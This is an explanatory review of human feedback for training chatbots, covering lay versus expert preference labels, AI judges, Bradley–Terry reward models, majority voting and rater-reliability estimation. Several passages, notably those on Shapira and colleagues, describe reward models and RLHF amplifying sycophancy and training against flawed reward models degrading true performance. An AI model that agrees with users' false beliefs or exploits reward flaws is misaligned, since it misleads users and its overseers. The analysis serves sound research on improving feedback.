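In the Oxford trial of chatbots for self-diagnosis, people were often shown the right answer and didn't choose it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in up to two of ten scenarios. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's. The trial ran in late 2024 and paid everyone a flat £2.25.

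When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. Participants who used search engines and websites instead had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. They were no better than the chatbot users at choosing what to do, and only about 43% of choices across all groups were right.

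The trouble arose partly because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the necessary information. This problem doesn't arise in rating work, where the question is already written.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were relevant. This was only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random, although some of the conditions they listed may have come from their own knowledge. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

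For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online. Each answered four questions, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5, for a median of about seven minutes per question. Half first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. When the researchers had asked GPT-3.5 directly, it had been right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, still below the 75% that GPT-3.5 scored alone. On the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong, participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those, the chatbot switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, about one in five of the 192, participants overcame the model's mistake by drawing out contradictions or piecing the answer together through questioning.

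Reading both arguments made participants significantly more accurate when GPT-3.5 was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Overall, the difference was small enough to be chance (73% against 69%). Half of the participants knew they could win a £6 bonus, which made no difference. But the bonus depended on whether another AI improved by imitating their questioning, and nobody won it, so this result is weak evidence about whether paying people to be right helps.

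### From accepting advice to labelling pairs

None of these experiments measured how often people prefer a wrong answer to a right one. A rater comparing two answers that disagree has something like the pair of arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, so she may catch errors that the freelancers with a single GPT-4 answer missed. If both answers contain the same mistake, as can easily happen when one chatbot wrote both, the comparison doesn't help her catch it, and her label carries no information about it, however well she is paid.

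Help can also raise people's average accuracy while doing little on the questions the AI got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on questions it had answered incorrectly. Preference labels are most valuable where the chatbot is wrong, because there they can correct it.

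Payment seems to reduce careless deference, but it can't give people knowledge they lack. It would probably help most with errors that any attentive adult could catch, like the ten cups of coffee in Wu and Aji's answers, or with code that a programmer could run. Research time is also expensive. At the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid, 50,000 labels would cost $875,000. Their freelancers' judgements were no more accurate than GPT-4's own answers.

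Changing the order of the work might be cheaper. A rater could look up how long to wait between doses, or write down her own answer, before reading either of the chatbot's answers. The ten people who searched without seeing GPT-4's answers worked roughly this way, and the physicians in the skin study deferred less when they made their own diagnosis first. Neither experiment tested whether this produces better preference labels.

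## Preference datasets labelled by both crowdworkers and experts

The studies so far measured people's opinions of an answer or their reliance on it, but reward models train on preference labels. Few public datasets record which answer lay raters and experts each chose from the same pair. The main exception is MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues released in 2024 with *Hybrid Preferences*, a paper on when to get labels from people and when to get them from an AI.

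The August 2026 preprint *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref chose opposite winners in about one in eleven of the comparisons where each group was unanimous. This is not direct evidence that crowdworkers' labels reverse the correct ranking in training data, because MultiPref doesn't record which answers were correct, and two groups with the same knowledge could have disagreed about as often.

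### What MultiPref records

MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons, each with a prompt and two AI-written answers. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. They chose an answer or called a tie, and said whether their preference was clear or slight. They also gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and reasons for their choices.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), which used the data to train reward models, defines the dataset's experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project recruited raters through Prolific and used their education to determine their expertise. This standard is looser than in the medical studies, where a specialist judged questions from her own specialty. For many of the prompts, no degree is relevant, so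 the experts are lay raters with more schooling. One such prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and another asks for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky".

Jha tried two other datasets and could use neither. PRISM gave each conversation to a single participant, so no two people rated the same answers. HelpSteer2 came with combined scores that didn't identify the raters. Zhang and colleagues released HelpSteer2's individual ratings, but crowdworkers produced all of them.

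### How often the two pools chose opposite winners

MultiPref was built on the assumption that raters within a pool would not differ from one another. Jha found that the two experts on a comparison gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Their 49.9% agreement is still better than chance. Raters could choose answer A, answer B or a tie, and a rough calculation from how common each label is suggests that two raters who ignored the answers would agree about 36% of the time.

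When the two people in a pool disagree, there is no majority label. To avoid choosing a rule for these cases, Jha's main analysis uses only the 2,885 comparisons (27.6% of the total) in which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The pools gave different labels to about 680 of these (23.6%). In most of the 680, one pool chose a winner and the other called a tie. The other 265 or so (9.2% of the 2,885) were reversals, in which the pools chose opposite winners.

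Including divided pools changes the results a great deal. In the table, "A, then B, then tie" means that a pool split between any two of these labels gets the one listed first.

| Treatment of a divided pool | Labels differ | Winner reverses | Models that change rank, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the comparison out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 |
| Count it as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 |
| A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 |
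| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 |

Suppose both experts and one crowdworker choose B, and the other crowdworker chooses A. The rule that puts A first and B second counts the crowd as choosing A, so the comparison becomes a reversal even though three of the four raters chose B. Such cases are common because raters chose B 1.78 times as often as A, and they explain much of the 29.8%.

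The same 265 or so reversals make up 9.2% of the 2,885 unanimous comparisons and 2.5% of all 10,461. If a divided pool counts as a tie, it can't oppose the other pool's winner, so only unanimous reversals remain. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because unanimous comparisons are probably the easier ones. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody can tell which answer a divided pair of labellers prefers without asking more people.

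### Whether expertise explains the reversals

Two pools of raters can reach opposite verdicts even when they don't differ in knowledge. Suppose 80% of experts and 80% of crowdworkers would choose answer A in a given comparison, the rest would choose B, and a pair from each pool judges it. The chance that both pairs are unanimous is (0.8² + 0.2²)², or about 46%, and the chance that they are unanimous for opposite answers is 2 × 0.8² × 0.2², or about 5%. So about 11% of the comparisons in which both pairs are unanimous would be reversals, slightly more than in MultiPref.

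Some real comparisons are close to unanimous and others are evenly split, and ties add a further complication. Still, the calculation shows that ordinary disagreement among similar people could produce a reversal rate of about 9%.

Jha's second dataset, from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, gives some support to this reading. It includes 292 comparisons that both the benchmark's creators and recruited experts judged. In the 246 where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. The rate of opposite winners was almost the same as in MultiPref, even though no crowdworkers took part. However, 8.5% is only about 21 comparisons, and the questions and models were different from MultiPref's.

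A researcher could settle this with MultiPref's own data by pairing each expert with one of the crowdworkers who labelled the same comparison, then counting how often these mixed pairs chose opposite winners. If they did so about as often as the actual expert and crowdworker pools, expertise would have contributed little to the 9.2%. Jha doesn't report this check.

### Why the ranking of six models stayed the same

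Developers also use preference data to rank models by how often their answers win. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref once with the experts' labels and once with the crowdworkers' labels, and got the same order. The two groups of raters in MT-Bench also produced identical rankings of its six models.

A ranking averages over thousands of comparisons, so opposite reversals largely cancel out. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the difference between their changes is larger than the gap between them. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The closest two models in MultiPref were 0.8 points apart, so they had an estimated 38% chance of swapping. An identical ranking was the most likely result, but it was partly due to luck, because at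 least one model changed place in 28% of the random samples of comparisons that Jha used to rank the models again.

The gaps shrink when more models fall in the same range of win rates. Ten evenly spaced models would be 2.2 points apart. Each neighbouring pair would have about a one in five chance of swapping, and the chance of at least one swap among the nine pairs would be 86%. Twenty models would be 1.1 points apart, and the chance of at least one swap would be 99.97%.

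These estimates assume that the changes in win rate are independent and normally distributed, which Jha could check on only six models. The failure they describe is also mild, because if two neighbours near the middle of a twenty-model ranking trade places, the best models are still at the top.

Even though the ranking is stable, the choice of raters could still harm a reward model, because the model trains on the individual labels. Jha expects reward models to inherit the differences between pools but didn't train one to test this. Some of the differences could cancel out in training if they don't run in a consistent direction.

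### AI judges that agreed more with the crowd

Jha tested AI judges, the language models that companies use to evaluate chatbots and to supply preference labels. Companies often justify using them by citing how frequently they agree with people. Jha had two versions of Qwen3.6 and one of Gemma-4 each judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing them every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowdworkers | Difference |
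|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

All three judges agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts'. The table covers only comparisons on which a judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. Jha's main measure, chosen in advance, counts every comparison and gives differences of 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points. Two of these could be due to chance, although all three were in the same direction.

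Answer order and reply format affected the judges more than the choice of human raters did. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons, depending on the judge. When Jha changed only one judge's required reply format, that judge's two sets of verdicts matched on just 47% of 500 sampled comparisons.

It is unknown why the judges lean towards the crowd. Jha first suspected that noise in the labels was weakening a real effect, in which case the more consistent judges should have leaned more strongly towards the crowd. They leaned less, so Jha withdrew the explanation. The judges may have learned the crowd's tastes from crowdworkers' preference data, but Jha doesn't know what data their developers used. The method may also contribute, because the comparisons were not limited to unanimous pools, so a tie rule must have decided many of the majorities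 that Jha compared the judges with.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found a similar pattern in dietetics and mental health. In both subjects, an AI judge agreed with lay users 80% of the time, more often than it agreed with specialists. When the researchers told the judge to act as an expert, its agreement with lay users fell to 76%, and its agreement with specialists rose. An 80% agreement rate therefore means little unless the developer says whom the judge agreed with. Agreement with lay users is not in itself a sign of error, but a judge that shares their verdicts can't correct the mistakes they miss.

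### What a reversal means without an answer key

Nobody has recorded which answers in MultiPref are correct, so a reversal doesn't show that the crowd was wrong. In some of the 265 reversals, experts may have noticed a false statement that crowdworkers missed. In others, the experts may have preferred technical language or the crowdworkers may have been right.

Zhang and colleagues examined why raters disagreed in MultiPref, but did not separate experts from crowdworkers. They counted a comparison as disputed if its four raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one preference was clear. About 39% of comparisons were disputed. In a sample of these, they judged that differences in length played a part in 38%, formatting in 20%, an ambiguous request in 20%, and errors in 14%. A disagreement could have several causes. The two answers to the question about necklaces differed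 in length, with 356 words in one and 53 in the other.

This suggests that most disagreements are about taste or about what the user meant. But the researchers identified the causes themselves, so they could also have missed a mistake that only a specialist would notice, and attributed the disagreement to length or complexity instead. Their method also can't detect a mistake that all four raters missed, because it only looks at disagreements.

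Two answers that differ in content may both be acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, instead of choosing the best. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. For example, 1957 and 1963 can both be reasonable answers to a question about Malaysia's independence, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia formed in 1963. The prompts were mostly about contested values and customs, so the share would probably be lower for factual questions. Some of MultiPref's reversals might also be choices between two answers that both pools would have marked as acceptable.

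The truthfulness ratings in MultiPref could help sort the reversals by cause. If both pools found the two answers equally truthful but preferred different ones, they probably disagreed about something other than the facts. If both experts thought B more truthful and both crowdworkers thought A more truthful, at least one pool was probably wrong about a fact, and on a question in the experts' field it was more likely the crowdworkers. Jha compared only the overall preferences.

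The ratings cannot replace an answer key, however, because they come from the same people who gave the preferences. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers barely distinguished correct answers from badly wrong ones even when asked about accuracy alone. Zhang and colleagues also cite research on HelpSteer2 in which raters' judgements of correctness matched their judgements of overall quality almost perfectly. A separate truthfulness rating may therefore repeat the overall preference. Having specialists check the 265 reversed comparisons against references would be more informative, and there are few enough to make this manageable.

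### What reward models do with disputed comparisons

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and found that the models did not give closer scores to two answers when raters disagreed about them. Using the size of the score gap to pick out the strongly disputed comparisons worked slightly worse than guessing, whether the models were trained on the majority's choice or on every rater's label. Reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, instead of one number, did better.

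Information about disagreement can also improve ordinary reward models. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models to score two answers further apart when MultiPref's four raters agreed more strongly. The models' accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test, was 3.0 percentage points higher than with the standard method. Most developers can't do this, because they collect only one label for each comparison. Raters can also agree on a wrong answer, and a model trained this way would be most confident about the mistakes they all shared.

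### Psychiatrists who disagreed on principle

If the experts in MultiPref disagreed only because a graduate degree is a poor measure of expertise, better-qualified experts should agree more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 had written to invented messages about mental health. After practising together with the rating scales for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

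The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087, for whether an answer was clear about an AI's limits, to 0.295, for how well it showed listening. Even for correctness, the value was 0.204.

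In interviews, the psychiatrists explained why their ratings for an AI's limits differed so much. Expert C gave a high mark only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and therefore gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that Expert A gave a 4. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe answer could fail by being so cold that the user closed the chat. Each standard was defensible, and more training on the scales would not show which one was right.

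Preference labels would probably contain less disagreement than these ratings. A psychiatrist who rates every answer one point lower than a colleague does reduces the intraclass correlation but may still choose the same answer from any pair. But the psychiatrists' standards would conflict on some pairs. If one answer to a person with panic attacks is warm and the other is plainer but includes a reminder that it comes from an AI, Expert B might choose the first and Expert C the second. Neither label would be a mistake, and a reward model trained on both would learn a compromise that matches neither psychiatrist's standards.

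Some of the paper's claims are less secure. It reports that disagreement was greatest on answers about suicide and self-harm, but its own figures show slightly more disagreement on answers about hallucinations, and the topics differed by at most 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every scale, then treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. Its description of Expert C as the strictest rater throughout depends on high harm scores meaning more harm. The three experts were all psychiatrists trained in the United States, so they can't represent the whole profession. Each rated every answer only once, so the study can't separate differences of principle from one person's inconsistency.

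Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical approach before they start, and that developers keep ratings from different approaches separate instead of averaging them. They also recommend treating strong disagreement as a sign that a person should review the case. This advice suits questions of clinical judgement, such as how firmly to direct someone in distress towards professional help. It is less useful for factual questions that physicians can look up, such as the minimum gap between paracetamol doses.

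## What a reward model learns when raters share a mistake

Most lay raters choose the wrong answer on some pairs of answers and only fail to notice an error on others. Arithmetic largely determines what a reward model learns from their labels, because developers widely use one formula to turn choices into scores.

### From scores to choices

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) applied it to people's choices between video-game clips less than two seconds long. If two answers have scores s(A) and s(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

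P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these percentages. The Elo ratings that Wu and Aji calculated use the same formula in different units.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows where the Bradley–Terry formula comes from. It assumes that each rater has a fixed value for each answer, that random noise changes both values when she compares two answers, and that she picks the one with the higher result. If the noise follows a bell-like curve called a Gumbel distribution, her choices follow the formula exactly. Training pools all raters' choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as likely as possible.

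The formula therefore allows for random slips but not for consistent mistakes. If a rater's fixed value for a wrong answer is too high, the reward model learns that value as her preference.

### Weighing correctness against style

An invented model makes the consequences easier to see. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no study. Suppose that a rater's score for an answer is

s = a × correctness + b × style

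A lay rater gives correctness a weight of a = 0.5 and style a weight of b = 1. An expert gives style the same weight but gives correctness four times as much, a = 2. The polished paracetamol answer is one unit worse than the plain one in correctness and 0.8 units better in style.

The polished answer scores 0.3 higher for the lay rater (−0.5 + 0.8), so she chooses it 57% of the time. It scores 1.2 lower for the expert (−2 + 0.8), who chooses it 23% of the time. The lay rater's small a could mean that she doesn't notice most errors or that she notices them and doesn't mind, and her labels would look the same either way.

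More labels make the estimates of a and b more precise but don't change their true values. With 100 lay labels on this pair, the developer's estimate of the polished answer's win rate would typically have a margin of error of about ten points, so she couldn't tell which answer raters prefer. With 10,000 labels, the margin would be about one point, and she could be confident that raters prefer the wrong answer.

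Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, and assume unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. If the raters' choices follow the formula, the reward model scores agreeing answers above correcting ones on average exactly when the raters favor agreeing answers on average. The raters' average uses the log odds of each choice, so strong preferences count more than weak ones.

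They also suggest that raters might share a mistake because a rater who holds the user's misconception will favour the answer that repeats it. They conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022.

A real reward model may also value style more than its raters do. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), features such as length had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. The two-property model assumes that training copies a and b exactly, so it may understate the problem.

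Some ways of reducing random error can make a shared mistake more consistent. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that raters label more pairs correctly when the two answers differ more, and proposes comparing answers to different questions to widen that difference. This works if raters give enough weight to correctness. But if the paracetamol answers differed twice as much in both correctness and style, the lay rater would choose the wrong one 65% of the time instead of 57%.

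### What voting can and cannot repair

A developer might ask several people to judge each pair of answers and keep the majority's choice. Suppose each rater independently picks the right answer with probability p. The majority of three raters is then right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where the first term is the chance that all three are right and the second is the chance that exactly two are.

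| Chance that one rater is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Voting magnifies whichever way raters lean, as Condorcet's jury theorem implies.

Raters can also average 0.61 accuracy when most of them are wrong on some pairs. Suppose they are right 80% of the time on 62% of the pairs, and 30% of the time on the other 38%, where the wrong answer is more polished. Their average is still 0.61. Taking the majority of three votes raises accuracy only to 0.64, and with a very large number of votes it falls back to 0.62, because the majority is then right on every easier pair and wrong on every misleading one. On the misleading pairs, three votes lower accuracy from 30% to 22%. If raters were all right or all wrong together on every pair, voting would not improve accuracy.

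Success does vary this much between items, as it did when Python programmers judged AI-written assertions.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates labelling errors that voting can remove from those it cannot. It divides error into parts that come from the item, the rater's lasting traits, and the moment, such as tiredness. In one example, raters judge the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. A rater without medical knowledge marks it false twice, while a rater with medical knowledge gets it right both times.

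Averaging over many raters removes the effects of tiredness, and of raters' traits if those traits bias labels in different directions. But if nobody in the pool has medical training, the missing knowledge affects everyone's label on the vitamin D claim in the same way, as if it were a property of the claim itself, and adding raters from the same pool doesn't remove that effect.

Majority voting can also lower a model's accuracy when many raters are simply unreliable. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Flan-T5, to classify Wikipedia comments as toxic, neutral or healthy. They used labels from the 150 crowdworkers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. The model reached 70.8% accuracy when trained on every individual label and 66.6% when trained on the majority label for each comment.

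### When picking the highest score makes answers worse

Whether a reward model's bias toward style makes a chatbot less accurate depends on how style and correctness are correlated in the answers the chatbot already writes.

Suppose a chatbot writes many answers to a question, and we score each answer's polish and correctness on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let r be the correlation between the two scores. If r is 0, polished answers are right as often as plain ones. If r is negative, more polished answers tend to be less correct.

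The developer sends the user the answer with the highest lay score. This raises correctness on average only if the lay score and correctness have a positive covariance. The covariance is a + b·r, because correctness contributes a and style contributes b times r, its correlation with correctness.

If both properties follow a bell curve, the best of 16 answers scores about 1.77 standard deviations above average. The expected change in correctness is then

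1.77 × (a + b·r) / √(a² + b² + 2abr)

The table gives this change, in standard deviations, for the lay rater (a = 0.5) and the expert (a = 2).

| Correlation r | Chosen by lay score | Chosen by expert score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| 0 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| −0.3 | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| −0.6 | −0.2 | +1.5 |

At r = 0, choosing by the lay score makes answers considerably more correct, although it ranks some wrong answers above right ones. Choosing with a perfect judge of correctness would gain 1.77, and lay ratings achieve less than half of that. Choosing by a rater's score makes answers less correct on average only when r falls below −a/b, which is −0.5 for this lay rater. Since a correlation can't go below −1, this can never happen in this model with raters who give correctness at least as much weight as style.

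An answer's appeal and its correctness could be negatively correlated if polish takes up space that facts would otherwise fill, or if users ask questions based on a false belief and prefer answers that agree with it. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, assertive answers contained more factual errors than cautious ones. That would be a negative correlation between confidence and correctness, though the cautious answers also made fewer claims.

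Shapira and colleagues give the exact result without assuming bell curves. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers changes the average of any property by N times the covariance between that property and u^(N−1), where u is the share of the chatbot's answers that score no higher than the one in question. For reinforcement learning, they analyse an idealised version in which training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A larger β means stronger training. In the two-property model, this shifts average correctness by β(a + b·r), so the sign of a + b·r again determines whether correctness rises or falls.

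If scores don't follow bell curves, training can make wrong answers rarer at first and more common as it gets stronger. Suppose a chatbot can write one correct answer and ten wrong ones, and writes the wrong ones equally often. Raters choose nine of the wrong answers over the correct one 55% of the time, but choose the tenth, an absurd one, only 10% of the time. The reward model then scores the nine 0.2 above the correct answer and the absurd one 2.2 below it, so the wrong answers average slightly below the correct one. Very light training makes wrong answers a little rarer, mostly by suppressing the absurd one. Stronger training makes them more common, because the other nine outscore the correct answer. A developer who tests a lightly trained chatbot could see an improvement that reverses with stronger training.

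The effect also shrinks when a chatbot rarely gets a question wrong. For an answer that is either right or wrong, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chatbot's initial chance of giving the wrong answer. This is 0.25 when the chatbot is wrong half the time and about 0.01 when it is wrong once in a hundred. So raters' taste for style matters most on questions a chatbot gets wrong about half the time, and newer models probably have fewer such questions.

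Shapira and colleagues also tested the predicted direction. For each question containing a false belief, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the best of N answers made agreement with the false belief more common on those questions as N grew, and less common on the others. This supports the covariance argument for sycophancy, but Shapira and colleagues didn't trace the reward models' preferences back to particular raters. In their 2024 experiment, Wen and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction for non-experts, because they trained chatbots on non-experts' approval.

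The calculations so far assume that the reward model copies the raters' scores perfectly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites work by Gao and colleagues, who found that training a chatbot hard against an imperfect reward model can make its true performance worse. The paper also cites later work reporting similar problems with methods that skip the reward model and train directly on preference labels.

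### Why held-out crowd labels hide the problem

Developers usually check a reward model by hiding some preference labels during training and counting how often the model predicts them. If the hidden labels come from the same raters, this measures how well the model has learned the raters' judgement, including their mistakes.

On the paracetamol pair, a reward model that ranks the polished wrong answer first matches 57% of lay labels, while one that ranks the correct answer first matches 43%. The same happens on average over many pairs. The table compares a reward model that has learned the lay rater's weights perfectly with one that has learned the expert's. It assumes that correctness and style are unrelated and each follow a bell curve, and that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

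| Weights the reward model has learned | Lay labels predicted | Expert labels predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Lay (a = 0.5) | 74% | 75% |
| Expert (a = 2) | 68% | 84% |

A developer who had only lay labels would discard the expert-trained model, because it is six points worse at predicting them. Testing on more lay labels would only make her more certain. Testing the lay-trained model on expert labels wouldn't reveal the problem by itself, because its score of 75% looks normal and is slightly higher than its score on its own raters. (The expert chooses more consistently, so the expert's labels are easier to predict.) The developer would see the problem only if she knew that a better model could reach 84%.

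For the same reason, the accuracy Ouyang and colleagues reported in predicting their contractors' choices can't show how much weight those contractors gave to correctness. Good calibration can't show this either.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

A developer could estimate how reliable each rater is and give more weight to labels from the more reliable ones. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) sets out this idea for reinforcement learning by adding a reliability β to the formula, so that a rater's choice depends on β × (s(A) − s(B)). (This β is unrelated to the strength of training.) At β = 0 she chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more often she picks the answer with the higher true score. β can differ between pairs because a rater may know one subject and not another.

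Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained simulated robots on feedback from four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different part of the task. In a walking task, always asking the teacher who knew most about the pair of behaviors being compared gave an average reward of 890, while choosing teachers at random gave 259. The researchers gave the algorithm each teacher's reliability, though, and left estimating it to later work.

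Their teachers also couldn't share a mistake, because a low β makes a teacher's choices more random but never leads her to prefer the worse option on average. The lay rater in the two-property model weighs the two properties differently from the expert, so no value of β can turn the expert's 23% for the polished answer into the lay rater's 57%.

More recent methods estimate reliability from the labels themselves. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate scores and raters' competence together from paired comparisons. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, also allow reliability to be negative, so the algorithm can reverse the labels of a rater who consistently prefers the worse option and learn from them. They don't need several people to judge the same pair, which suits developers who collect only one label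 per comparison.

When reliability can be negative, the labels alone can't distinguish good raters with one set of scores from bad raters with the opposite scores, because reversing the sign of every score and every rater's reliability leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues start training with equal scores and equal reliability for every rater, which lets the majority set the direction. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one who reversed the true ranking, the method found the right direction every time. With one reliable rater and three who reversed the ranking, it never did, and it treated the reliable rater as unreliable. They describe this as a majority rule, not a guarantee of correctness, and found that extra labels brought no comparable improvement when adversarial raters dominated.

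These simulations overstate how often a real crowd is wrong, because lay raters don't reverse every preference. But they show the problem with pairs where most of the crowd is mistaken, which is that an expert who disagrees appears to be the one in error.

Ghiasvand and colleagues reported a more hopeful result with a method that treats each label as a mixture of the right answer and a random guess, and estimates how often each rater guesses while training the model. In one simulation, three raters labelled different questions about everyday physical tasks, each with two possible answers. One rater was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%, so about 63% of the labels were wrong. The largest model's accuracy on new questions was 26% with ordinary training, 76% with their method, and 78% when trained on correct labels.

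This seems to contradict the majority rule, but Flan-T5 may have already learned enough everyday physics from its large body of training text to favor the reliable rater's answers. The paper, however, attributes the larger gains in bigger models to their capacity. A reward model also starts as a copy of a language model, so one that has already learned the four-hour rule might not pick up the mistake of raters who don't know it. The experiment is not yet enough to rely on, because it used questions with fixed answers, not preference labels. On two-way choices, the method also estimated the reliable rater's expertise at only 0.28. In a medium-sized model, accuracy fell from 65% to 44% when the number of raters rose from three to ten and only one was reliable.

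The method gains little when raters are similar. On Wikipedia comments labelled once each by the best and worst crowdworkers, it raised accuracy in detecting personal attacks from 84.7% to 92.4%, but on a dataset of emotions labelled by trained raters of similar quality, it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A pool in which everyone lacks medical training is like the emotions dataset because no rater stands out as better informed. The older Dawid–Skene method (1979) has a related weakness. It estimates each rater's error rates from items that several people have labelled, and when two of three simulated raters were unreliable, it did worse than using every label unchanged.

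These methods lack information from outside the pool of raters. Hosseini and colleagues leave adding it to future work, but describe an earlier project in which Czempin and colleagues used a small set of trusted labels to choose among versions of their model. Another option, which Shapira and colleagues propose for sycophancy, is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers with a known fault. This requires a reliable detector of the fault, and detecting a wrong drug dose would take knowledge that the raters lack.

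A developer who knows which raters are experts can avoid the estimation problem by adding their labels to the pool. In the two-property model, the correct answer wins most comparisons once experts supply more than about 22% of the labels on the paracetamol pair. The share would have to be larger if lay raters favoured the wrong answer more strongly or the experts were less consistent.

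## Tests of whether reward models favour confident wording over correct answers

The two-property model predicts that a reward model trained on non-experts' labels will score some confident wrong answers above correct ones. Researchers can check this without recruiting raters, because a reward model will score any text. They change an answer's wording but not its content, as in the experiments on raters, and compare the scores of the two versions.

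For the paracetamol question, a researcher would write the correct answer and the wrong one, each with and without the opening words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Bias After Another* that a reward model able to tell correct answers from wrong ones should score the direct correct answer highest, followed by the hedged correct one, the hedged wrong one and the direct wrong one. A hedge makes a correct answer slightly less useful, but makes a wrong one less dangerous because it warns the reader. The worst failure is to score the direct wrong answer above the hedged correct one.

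### Scores for an opening phrase

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024; a different Zhou from the COVID-19 study) describes an early test of an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The model scored the opening words of replies to questions such as "What is the capital of X?", with no answer included. Direct openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

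If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between direct and hedged openings implies that a rater would choose the direct one more than 99% of the time. That reading is probably too literal, because the reward model was trained on complete answers and its scores for half a sentence may not apply to them.

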